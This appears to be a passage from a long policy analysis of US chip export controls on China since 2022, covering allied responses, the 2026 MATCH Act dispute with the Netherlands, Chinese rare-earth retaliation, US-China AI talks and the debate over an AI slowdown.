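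A former Biden official told the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, for *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), that the Netherlands had joined the agreement only "under significant duress". The official said Washington had kept its extraterritorial rules in the background as "hammers" that it did not want to use. Dutch cooperation is therefore good evidence that the controls did not split the alliance, but weaker evidence that the Dutch government shared the American view of China.

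### South Korean factories in China

South Korea worried mainly about the memory chip factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, because the October 2022 controls threatened to cut some of them off from American equipment. According to CNAS, SK Hynix said it might have to close certain operations there. The Commerce Department quickly gave both companies, and Taiwan's TSMC, licences to continue for one year. CSIS reported that the companies took this as a "warning" rather than an "olive branch". Kilcrease thought one year was much too short for an industry that plans its investments over a decade, and proposed licences of at least five years.

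The Biden administration later granted waivers that let the three companies send restricted equipment to their Chinese plants, as long as it was below the most advanced level. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the administration put the unity of the coalition ahead of the effectiveness of the embargo. That is partly right, because any advanced factory in China gives local engineers and suppliers some experience. But BIS had promised from the start to judge allied-owned fabs case by case, and a machine in a Samsung factory does not increase what SMIC or Huawei can make. The waivers avoided a dispute while weakening the controls fairly little.

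South Korea cooperated less with the United States than the Netherlands or Japan did. Its companies reduced their exports of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules, but according to Lind and Mastanduno, the government had passed no such controls of its own by 2025. They attribute this to fear of Chinese economic retaliation and of being drawn into a war between the United States and China. The chairman of SK Hynix said "we won't be able to recover" from losing the Chinese market.

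### Did Dutch and Japanese toolmakers take American orders?

The allied rules came nine to eleven months after the American ones, which gave Chinese fabs time to buy equipment from allied suppliers. In June and July 2023 China imported about 70 percent more chipmaking equipment than a year earlier, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. This looks like the shift to non-American suppliers that industry had warned about.

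Most of ASML's sales, however, did not displace sales by American firms, because ASML sells lithography machines and its main competitors in that business are Japanese. Chinese fabs were hurrying to buy these machines before the Dutch restrictions began, which weakened the controls.

Tokyo Electron is a better test, because it competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition. It did well in China, earning more than 40 percent of its 2025 revenue there. But by Gregory Allen's figures, the combined revenue of the three largest American toolmakers grew faster in China than elsewhere over 2016 to 2024 as a whole, though not in every year. In 2024 American firms still had about twice Japan's share of the world market for dry etching machines.

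American toolmakers probably lost orders from China's most advanced fabs, where the October 2022 controls applied, and Tokyo Electron was well placed to win some of them. These figures can't show how many, because they combine advanced fabs with the much larger number that make older chips. They do rule out the strongest form of the forecast, that allied firms would take over the market and American ones would collapse. By 2025 Chinese toolmakers were a more serious threat to American sales than allied firms were.

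ASML has since become less dependent on China, which accounted for 29.1 percent of its revenue in 2025. Quell, in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026), reports that the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. That share can fall without Chinese customers buying much less, because demand for AI chips has raised ASML's sales elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had record revenue of €11.7 billion and more than doubled its profit from a year earlier.

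### From listed machines to repairs

After 2023 the argument moved from sales of new machines to the servicing of machines that Chinese fabs already had. A government that can stop servicing has some power over machines sold years ago. Washington asked ASML to stop servicing its Chinese customers' machines, which would have meant breaking the sales contracts in which ASML had promised that service. Early in President Trump's second term, US officials raised the matter again with the Netherlands and Japan.

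Meanwhile, Washington claimed authority over more foreign equipment. In October 2023 it stopped exempting advanced lithography machines with only a small amount of American content. Lind and Mastanduno write that the Biden administration also told allies it would consider its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment containing any American-origin chip. Allen and Goldston explain that this includes chips made with American machines, which in effect means every chip in the world.

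BIS, however, exempted the Netherlands and Japan, much as Kilcrease had recommended in 2023. The exemption gave both countries a reason to keep their own controls and let Washington avoid using its strongest legal tool against close allies.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that would largely replace this arrangement with a deadline. Under the MATCH Act (short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), the US government would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt the new American restrictions. If they did not, it could impose those restrictions on their companies itself. Huxiu lists the main ones:

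- a ban on selling China any immersion DUV machine, along with certain etching and deposition machines
- a ban on servicing them, which includes remote repairs, software updates and training
- wider limits for the factories of named companies, among them SMIC, Huawei and the toolmaker Naura

About 343 of ASML's immersion machines are already in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Bank of America estimated that a complete ban on sales and servicing would cut ASML's revenue by 14 or 15 percent. That is less than the 20 percent of revenue ASML expects to earn in China, so the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, may have exaggerated when he said the company could be unable to do any business there.

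Sjoerdsma objected mainly to the United States deciding for the Netherlands, which he told the Dutch parliament in November "will not be dictated to". Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) reports that he also said the bill covers technologies that cannot be used to make AI chips, and that his government would try to stop it from taking effect even if Congress passed it. The Dutch government also complained that Washington was restricting its allies while letting powerful American AI chips go to China. The complaint had merit, because the United States had licensed Nvidia's H200 for sale there.

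ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued that a ban on servicing would backfire. He said that other technicians could take over the work, and that a ban would force China to build an independent repair industry, so the Netherlands and its allies would permanently lose their influence. He has a large business to protect. Khan and Flynn, however, had assumed in 2020 that Chinese companies could not keep foreign machines running without the manufacturers. Chinese firms have since learned to make some spare parts for American machines, but maintaining hundreds of immersion machines well enough to make advanced chips is much harder.

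Other European politicians soon joined in. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes an unusually coordinated appeal by Dutch members of parliament. It also reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten, standing beside President Macron in Paris, called the proposed curbs "extremely unwise". Ma, in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), cites a Reuters report that the Dutch government was working with Germany, France and the European Commission, and that countermeasures were under discussion. Ma writes for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper with an obvious interest in a Western split, but the Dutch and Reuters reports are enough to show the dispute is serious.

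Supporters of the bill want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass by the end of December. But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the proposal too broad and thinks it could be delayed until the following year. Gallego still expects enough political support for continued limits on advanced chip technology. Japan, like the Netherlands, has something to lose, because the bill could also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

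The timing of the Dutch government's objections suggests that it is concerned about more than money. It accepted restrictions in 2023 and extended them in 2024, but objected far more strongly in 2026, when ASML was earning record revenue and a smaller share of it came from China. The bill would cost ASML more than the earlier rules did, but it would also take away the Dutch government's control over its own licences, which the earlier rules had preserved.

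### The Cold War precedent

Lind and Mastanduno expected this kind of dispute before Congress took up the bill. They compared the chip controls with CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list of banned goods was short. As the list grew, members asked for more exceptions, which reached thousands a year in the 1970s. Some members also ignored the rules.

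The most famous violation came to light in 1987, when American analysts found that Soviet submarines had become much quieter. Japan's Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make better propellers. Toshiba had at first refused to sell, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. Companies in a coalition may give up sales only while they believe their competitors are doing the same, which is why critics in 2022 thought a purely American ban could not last.

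An earlier crisis resembles the MATCH Act more closely. In the early 1980s, European countries were working with the Soviet Union on a pipeline. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions and applied them to European companies as well. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and normally a close ally, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

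Lind and Mastanduno think cooperation is harder now than it was under CoCom. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan and South Korea. China also does not threaten the Netherlands as directly as Soviet forces threatened Western Europe. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, but Washington now negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese companies can stockpile during the talks. Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless advise against a new CoCom, because countries such as South Korea might refuse to join if they had to choose a side openly.

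Their comparison also gives a reason to expect the coalition to survive. CoCom lasted more than a decade after the pipeline crisis and closed only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Allies can quarrel bitterly over one American measure and still enforce others. In 2026 the Netherlands has not gone as far as the European governments did in the 1980s. It kept its licence rules for DUV machines after Washington relaxed its own limits on AI chips, and it objects to the new bill, not to the controls it adopted in 2023.

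The strain has therefore been smaller than critics predicted, and it came later. Kilcrease's forecast has been the most accurate, because she tied it to what Washington would do next. Allies cooperated when Washington accepted partial controls and offered them exemptions, and the threat of compulsion has produced the reaction she feared. The October 2022 controls are only partly to blame for that reaction, since Congress could have left the 2023 arrangement alone. The controls would have backfired only if the quarrel led the Netherlands or Japan to abandon restrictions they would otherwise have kept. The most damaging reversal would be for the Dutch to let ASML sell EUV machines to China, which they have refused to do since before the controls.

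## Did the controls worsen the rivalry and the prospects for AI agreements?

China has retaliated against the chip controls, but its most damaging measures came in 2025, when it was also responding to American tariffs. Nobody can tell whether the controls have made war more or less likely. The two governments have discussed the risks of AI several times since the controls began, but have agreed on little beyond further talks.

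Relations were already bad in October 2022, which helped to produce the controls and affected their timing. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former officials for a Carnegie Endowment (2026) study of how the Biden administration carried out its China strategy. They report that the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, had a plan for the controls by late 2021, but that departments argued over it for months. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises. One official said that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the controls. NSC officials expected the controls to damage relations further but thought that slowing China's technology was worth it.

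### How China retaliated

Beijing's complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 cost American companies nothing. Its later measures did more harm, and they had different causes:

| Date | Chinese measure | What came just before | Likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Limits on buying Micron's memory chips | Dutch and Japanese agreement to restrict equipment | Chip controls, from the timing |
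| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Publication of the Dutch equipment rules | Chip controls, from the timing |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling those metals to the US | New US chip rules | Chip controls |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Sweeping US tariffs | Tariffs |
| October 2025 | Much wider rare earth controls | A wider US export blacklist | Export controls and the trade war |

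In May 2023 China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron because its products had failed a security review. Beijing did not mention the chip controls, but Micron was an easy company to punish because Chinese customers could buy memory from South Korea instead. Micron estimated that a low double-digit percentage of its revenue was at risk.

On 3 July 2023 China announced that, for national security reasons, exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and in optical equipment, would need licences from August. The timing suggests that China was responding to the chip controls, since the announcement came days after the Dutch government published its export rules for chipmaking equipment and three days before Janet Yellen, the US Treasury Secretary, arrived in Beijing. China's recorded exports of both metals fell to zero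 in August, then resumed as officials granted licences.

Chivvis and Hsia describe China's response to the technology restrictions of 2023 and 2024 as comparatively subdued. They attribute much of this restraint to private talks between Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, which let Washington warn Beijing of its plans and explain them. However, the former officials they interviewed had a reason to overrate their own diplomacy. China may also have held back because its economy was weak and its fabs were still buying foreign machines, purchases that a harsher response might have put at risk.

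China's December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is the clearest case of retaliation for chip controls. It came one day after BIS issued new chip rules, and China's commerce ministry complained that Washington was abusing export controls. A week later China opened an antitrust case against Nvidia. Beijing probably had a second motive for the ban. Chivvis and Hsia think it was also meant as a warning to the incoming Trump administration.

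Rare earths gave China much more power. These metals go into the strong magnets used in cars, aircraft and weapons, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. The Next Web calls this retaliation for the tariffs, which the timing suggests is very probably right. Within weeks, some carmakers had to stop production lines because they could not get magnets.

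Chips then became part of the bargaining. In May 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to speed up rare earth licences. That month the administration also decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was part of the deal over magnets.

In October 2025 China claimed control over many goods made abroad with small amounts of its rare earths. The rule resembled the American foreign direct product rule and set up case-by-case reviews for rare earths used in making advanced chips. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China's commerce ministry cited that extension when it defended the rare earth rule. China was therefore responding at least partly to export controls, but those controls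 covered far more than chips.

Trump and Xi suspended much of this at a meeting in South Korea on 30 October. According to The Star's *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset* (2025), China suspended its rare earth curbs for a year and resumed buying soybeans, while the United States cut tariffs by 10 percentage points. Kilcrease, who had studied the allies' response to the chip controls, told the newspaper that the two sides were undoing measures taken "since the start of the Trump administration". The October 2022 controls stayed in place.

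The truce still covered some chip disputes. According to the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, a US fact sheet said China would end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump and Xi had discussed chip sales and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying some, though not the advanced Blackwell chips. The leaders have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027. But in May 2026 Chinese controls were still limiting Western supplies of magnets, according to The Next Web.

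Chivvis and Hsia write that the American chip controls led Beijing to seek "technological deterrence", the ability to threaten the United States and its allies with restrictions of its own. China's rare earth controls gave it that ability and, according to Lutnick, helped it get H20 chips. This is probably the best evidence that the chip controls sharpened the rivalry, because they gave China a reason to build up leverage that it could also use in other disputes. But China had already withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands, and in April 2025 the American tariffs alone gave it a reason to restrict them again.

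### Does less trade make war more likely?

The argument that the controls raise the risk of war concerns Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. A war would probably stop that production. As long as Chinese companies could buy the chips, China would have shared the loss. After American rules cut off its access to the most advanced AI chips, China had less to lose, while the United States and its allies depended on Taiwan as much as before.

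The opposing argument from 2022 was that slowing China could postpone the dangerous period when it overtakes the United States. In that period, the United States may prefer to fight while it can still win, and China may overestimate its strength. A delay would leave more time to strengthen Taiwan's defences or reach a political settlement.

Yet the same reasoning can make the controls look dangerous. If China's leaders believe the controls will leave them ever further behind in military AI, China becomes the country with a reason to act early. But they lose little by waiting if they expect to make their own advanced chips soon.

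A simple inequality shows how these effects combine. China gains more from attacking than from waiting if

$$pV - C - L > W$$

where $p$ is its chance of winning, $V$ is the value of winning, $C$ is the cost of fighting, $L$ is the trade it would lose and $W$ is what it expects to get by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ is 0.5, $V$ is 100, $C$ is 40, $L$ is 20 and $W$ is 0. The left side is −10, so China waits. Now suppose that the controls reduce each quantity in turn:

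| Effect of the controls | Left side | Value of waiting | China's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 0 | Wait |
| Lost trade falls from 20 to 5 | 5 | 0 | Attack |
| The chance of winning also falls to 0.4 | −5 | 0 | Wait |
| The value of waiting also falls to −10 | −5 | −10 | Attack |

The answer is different in every row, and nobody can measure these quantities well enough to know which row is most accurate. The calculations also leave out American decisions and accidental wars.

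Four years without a war are weak evidence about whether the controls raised the risk of one. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of four peaceful years would be 96 percent, and if the controls had doubled the risk to 2 percent, the chance would still be 92 percent. The controls by themselves have also decoupled the two economies only slightly, because they covered a small part of the chips China imports and a much smaller part of its total trade with the United States.

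Tension between the two governments has followed events around Taiwan more closely than it has followed the chip rules. Chivvis and Hsia report that Beijing cut off official communications after Pelosi's visit. It did so again in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. When Wang met Sullivan that May, he called American policy on Taiwan the biggest risk in the relationship. China suspended nuclear arms talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan.

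Military contacts matter most for preventing an accidental war, and they also broke down mainly for reasons other than the chip controls. Li Shangfu, China's defence minister for part of 2023, had been under US sanctions since 2018 and refused to meet his American counterpart because of them. China agreed to resume military talks in November 2023, less than a month after BIS tightened the chip controls.

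The controls added to the mistrust. Chivvis and Hsia name them, along with arms sales to Taiwan and the Chinese balloon, as reasons it took until May 2023 to set up the talks between Sullivan and Wang. Beijing had also become convinced that Washington was using export controls to undercut China's whole economy, and Sullivan spent part of the meetings trying to persuade Wang otherwise.

### What the two governments have agreed on AI

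The talks on AI have continued under two American presidents:

- November 2023: Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain. Two weeks later Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to begin talks on the risks of advanced AI.
- May 2024: Officials held the first of these talks in Geneva, where the Chinese side also protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.
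- November 2024: Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time that China had accepted shared language on AI with the United States, according to Chivvis and Hsia.
- May 2026: Trump visited Beijing, and China announced a dialogue on AI afterwards. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had issued no similar statement.
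- September 2026: Xi visited Washington, where the leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that, according to the White House, they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".
- November 2026: At a meeting in Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

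Apart from the statement on nuclear weapons, these are mainly agreements to talk. But they contradict the strongest forecast, which was that China would refuse to discuss AI risks while the controls stood. The Woodside meeting took place 29 days after BIS tightened the chip rules. The Shenzhen meeting was on 19 November 2026, the day the new American rule on remote access took effect. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport. He had not done that for any foreign leader since taking power, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). But a warm welcome is easy to give, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip curbs to test the improvement in relations.

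The controls might still have kept the two countries from agreeing on more. Chivvis and Hsia conclude that the lack of progress on AI, climate and health under Biden probably had more to do with weak support from both parties in Congress and China's own reluctance than with the controls. Chinese officials often treated talks as a reward for good American behaviour, while Washington thought both sides should hold them whatever else was happening. But Chivvis and Hsia had no access to Chinese decision-makers, so they can't say how much the controls contributed to that reluctance.

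In 2026 Washington has often seemed less willing than Beijing to cooperate on AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi used the Shenzhen summit to call for joint work on AI security and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Xi may not have been entirely sincere, since the country that is behind has more to gain from rules that slow the leader, and a call for cooperation requires no concessions until someone proposes inspections.

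Before the controls, Treasury Secretary Yellen and her deputy argued that China would catch up anyway, and that the United States would have more influence in talks about AI if Chinese systems ran on American technology. Commerce Secretary Raimondo shared much of this view, but Biden sided with the NSC. The Treasury's argument, which resembles Khan's case for keeping China dependent on imported chips, has never been fairly tested, because the United States loosened its chip rules in 2025 and 2026 during trade talks, not in return for commitments on AI.

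### What do people in China say about a slowdown?

In 2026 leaders of American AI companies began to call for slower development, which made the connection between chip controls and AI agreements more concrete. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) compares China's reactions to different versions of the idea. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but the government made no statement.

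On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that combined the same proposal with demands for tighter chip controls. He urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. Within days China's Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Editorials there and in the *China Daily* described a two-step plan in which the United States would hold China back and then use its lead to write the rules for everyone.

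Sheehan and Zhuang found that these attacks mostly concerned what Amodei had said about China and barely mentioned slowing down. This suggests that linking a slowdown to chip controls makes it harder for Beijing to accept. But the essay also differed from the earlier statements in other ways. Amodei described the Chinese Communist Party as the main authoritarian threat, and he published it just before Trump and Xi were due to meet, as The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) points out. A slowdown proposal that didn't mention chips might have angered Beijing as much if it had used the same language about the party.

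Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted a slowdown was feasible. In private conversations, some influential people in Chinese AI policy were increasingly worried about the most advanced systems and interested in slowing development as one response. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by a research group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, includes a warning that AI could in the long term cause human extinction. These statements show that some people in China have this concern, but not how much influence they have over Xi.

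In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a *Global Times* article (Qi, 2026), other Chinese experts argue that Americans who want to slow down and those who want to press ahead both aim to contain China. They have some basis for this view, since Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had just said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its advantage over China. Heim had hoped in 2023 that the controls would weaken that argument in Washington, but after four years they had not yet done so.

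The official anger had limited consequences. Later in September, Xi went to Washington and agreed to the AI safety channel. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) had already suggested a way to make progress without settling the chip dispute. Sheehan calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" and describes it as modest and pragmatic.

### Are the controls compatible with avoiding a race?

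Participants in the 2022 online discussions already worried that the controls would convince Beijing it was in an AI arms race. As leading AI companies backed tighter controls, this worry became a dispute about what people concerned about AI should support.

When ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he reconciled the controls with his fear of a race, he answered that "the two things aren't really opposed". He was worried about the United States and China being equally matched, because neither could then slow down without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, but warned that the American lead over China limits how much they can slow down.

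A simplified calculation shows why the lead matters. Suppose that American developers are six months ahead, measured at the speed at which Chinese developers are now advancing. If the Americans stop, the time until China draws level is

$$\text{time available} = \frac{\text{lead}}{\text{China's relative speed}}$$

At China's current speed, the lead is six months. If tighter controls halve that speed, the lead becomes twelve months. In November, Amodei (2026) suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. A six-month lead would cover two or three such waits, and a twelve-month lead four to six.

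In the same formula, the critics' case is that the controls could raise China's speed by pushing Beijing into a race. At 1.2 times the current speed, the six months would shrink to five. This is the less likely outcome on the evidence about chips so far, since the controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power, and Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to widen that gap in 2027. But developers can also gain speed from better algorithms or from copying American models, and we can't tell from the formula whether Beijing would have agreed to slow down without the controls.

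Critics also doubt that the United States would use a longer lead to slow down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to win support for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. It cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed AI safety regulation on the grounds that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk from AI. People who support chip controls for safety reasons may therefore strengthen an argument that can also justify faster AI development. To address this, Amodei proposes laws that would make American developers slow down, but Congress has not passed any.

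The critics could also point to Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company competes with Chinese developers that would gain from having more chips. Tarun Chhabra, who spoke for Anthropic before a Senate committee in December 2025, also has a personal stake because he helped design the October 2022 controls at the NSC. Chhabra (2025) told the committee that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap, and that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

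In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on an earlier essay by Amodei, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks that Amodei's aggressively adversarial way of describing China makes a good outcome less likely. This middle position is reasonable, given that Chinese officials reacted mostly to how Amodei wrote about China. It may be hard to maintain in practice, because any American politician who votes for controls on China has to explain why China should not have the chips.

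Some supporters add that the diplomatic damage is already done, so lifting the controls now would give up their benefits without restoring trust. Evidence from the past year is mixed. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the easing of some American chip controls as part of a gradual de-escalation on both sides, so concessions may have created some goodwill. But the two governments were also cutting tariffs, and Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips that Washington had cleared for sale.

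The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for a verified slowdown in China, and a critic who thinks the controls provoke a race might accept them on those terms. Amodei wrote in an essay on AI policy that safety advocates had backed chip controls partly to keep future options open. The United States has been giving up this leverage for other things. It exchanged H20 licences for magnets in 2025 and allowed H200 sales in return for a quarter of the revenue. It has not publicly asked China for any commitment on AI safety in exchange for chips.

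## How much of what followed did the controls cause?

By Yole Group's count, Chinese toolmakers supplied 8 percent of their home market in 2021 and 23 percent in 2025. To find out what the October 2022 controls had to do with this, we would also need to know what the 2025 share would have been if BIS had never issued them:

$$\text{effect of the controls} = \text{what happened} - \text{what would have happened without them}$$

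The controls nearly doubled the share if it would otherwise have been 12 percent, and made no difference if it would have been 23 percent anyway. It might even have been 30 percent without them, because they cut off much of the foreign help available to Chinese toolmakers. Gregory Allen points out in his study of allied export controls for CSIS that until October 2022 foreign companies could generally sell these toolmakers parts and expert advice.

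A forecast can come true without the controls having caused the outcome. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so researchers can only estimate it by looking for other causes, checking whether trends changed after October 2022, and comparing companies that lost access to American technology with similar companies that kept it.

### What was China already doing?

The Chinese government had wanted its own chip industry since long before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. The national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, started in 2014 with $21 billion, and the Made in China 2025 targets followed in 2015. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the controls.

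According to CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, the decisive moment for China's leaders was April 2018, when Washington barred ZTE from buying American chips. ZTE had illegally sold equipment containing American technology to Iran. It pleaded guilty in 2017, then broke the terms of its settlement and lied about it. International telecoms standards specified many of the American chips, so ZTE had no substitutes and its factories stopped. Within months it was close to bankruptcy, and it survived because President Trump stepped in at Xi Jinping's request.

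The Chinese government responded quickly. That July the science ministry's newspaper ran a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, seven of them in chips. In November Xi said protectionism was forcing China to "travel the road of self-reliance", and state media deleted the phrase from their international editions. Chinese companies began buying far more chips and machines than they needed, and foreign suppliers called these orders "non-market demand". In 2019 the Big Fund received a second round of money. In July 2020, after Washington had also restricted Huawei, a government directive called Document No. 8 exempted some chip companies from profit tax for up to ten years and treated imports of chipmaking equipment as a temporary necessity.

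A senior American official told CSIS that even before the controls, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven" in its efforts to remove American and allied technology. The official had a reason to say so, because if China was already trying as hard as it could, the controls could not have made it try harder. But the dates of the funds and directives support the official's claim.

Xi's speeches also cast doubt on Chivvis and Hsia's view that the chip controls led Beijing to seek "technological deterrence". In April 2020, Xi was already calling for foreign supply chains to depend more on China so that China could deter others from cutting it off.

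Given this history, the October 2022 controls deserve less of the blame, but American export controls in general don't, because the measures against ZTE and Huawei were export controls too. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026) reports Xu Zhijun's view that American restrictions had strengthened China's chip industry. Xu was talking about the years since Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, so someone could agree with him and still think that the October 2022 controls added little.

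### Did the trend change after October 2022?

If the controls sped China up, its spending and progress should have grown faster afterwards than before. The main measures give no clear answer:

| Measure | Before the controls | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| New money for the Big Fund | About $20 billion in 2014, $28 to $35 billion in 2019 | $47.5 billion in 2024 |
| Research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers | Explosive growth from 2015 | Fast growth, but slower |
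| China's equipment imports | $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 | $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023 |
| Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market | 8 percent in 2021 | 23 percent in 2025 |

The figure for the Big Fund's third round comes from CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. Whether state funding accelerated depends on the size of the second round. CSIS puts it at $35 billion, which would mean growth slowed, from 67 percent between the first and second rounds to 36 percent between the second and third. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), puts the first two rounds at $20 billion and $28 billion. With those figures, growth sped up from 40 percent to 70 percent.

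The research spending is better evidence against a backfire. Allen took figures from the accounts of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that growth in their research spending slowed somewhat after 2021. He suggests that the earlier American measures had already made China about as determined as it could be, while the 2022 controls made foreign help harder to get. Another possibility is that Chinese fabs bought fewer Chinese machines because they were spending so much on foreign ones before further bans arrived. Allen does not think the data can show which explanation is right. Growth rates also tend to fall as companies get bigger. And the figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no accounts. Because those subsidiaries are recent, the omission understates spending mainly in the later years.

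Chinese toolmakers' market share nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025. If it had grown at the same proportional rate over the previous four years, it would have been just under 3 percent in 2017. Growth therefore sped up after 2021 only if the 2017 share was higher than that.

New factories take even longer to show the effects of the controls. Bonnet and colleagues cite data in which China's share of world chip production rises by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, which seems too large for one year. Whatever the true increase, most fabs that opened in 2023 must have been under way before the controls, because companies need years to plan and build a fab.

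The controls' effect on AI chips is hard to measure because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the controls, and demand for AI chips soared around the world. Huawei would probably have sold many more AI chips even if Nvidia had been free to sell in China. Google and Amazon have also designed their own, though no export control stops them from buying Nvidia's. But the boom in demand does not by itself explain why Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95 percent to 34 percent. American restrictions, and later Beijing's limits on imports, must account for much of that fall.

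Comparing industries helps a little in judging what the controls caused. Allen cites a 2024 analysis in which Bernstein expected China to beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. He argues that China's progress depended on how difficult each technology was, not on how tightly Washington controlled it. Feith's example of solar panels supports this, because China came to dominate even the machines that make solar cells, though there were no American export controls on them. A cutoff may still matter more for chips, because foreign chipmaking machines are so much better that Chinese fabs had little reason to try local ones.

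### What did American suppliers lose?

The best-known study of costs to American companies is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It covers 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its trade blacklists, and 250 such events between 2010 and 2022. For each event, it compares the supplier's share price with what general market movements would predict, from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after.

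The suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 percent more than expected, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in total. The suppliers also broke off more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, perhaps because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, they did not make up for the losses with new customers in the United States or friendly countries. The blacklisted Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from existing suppliers outside the United States.

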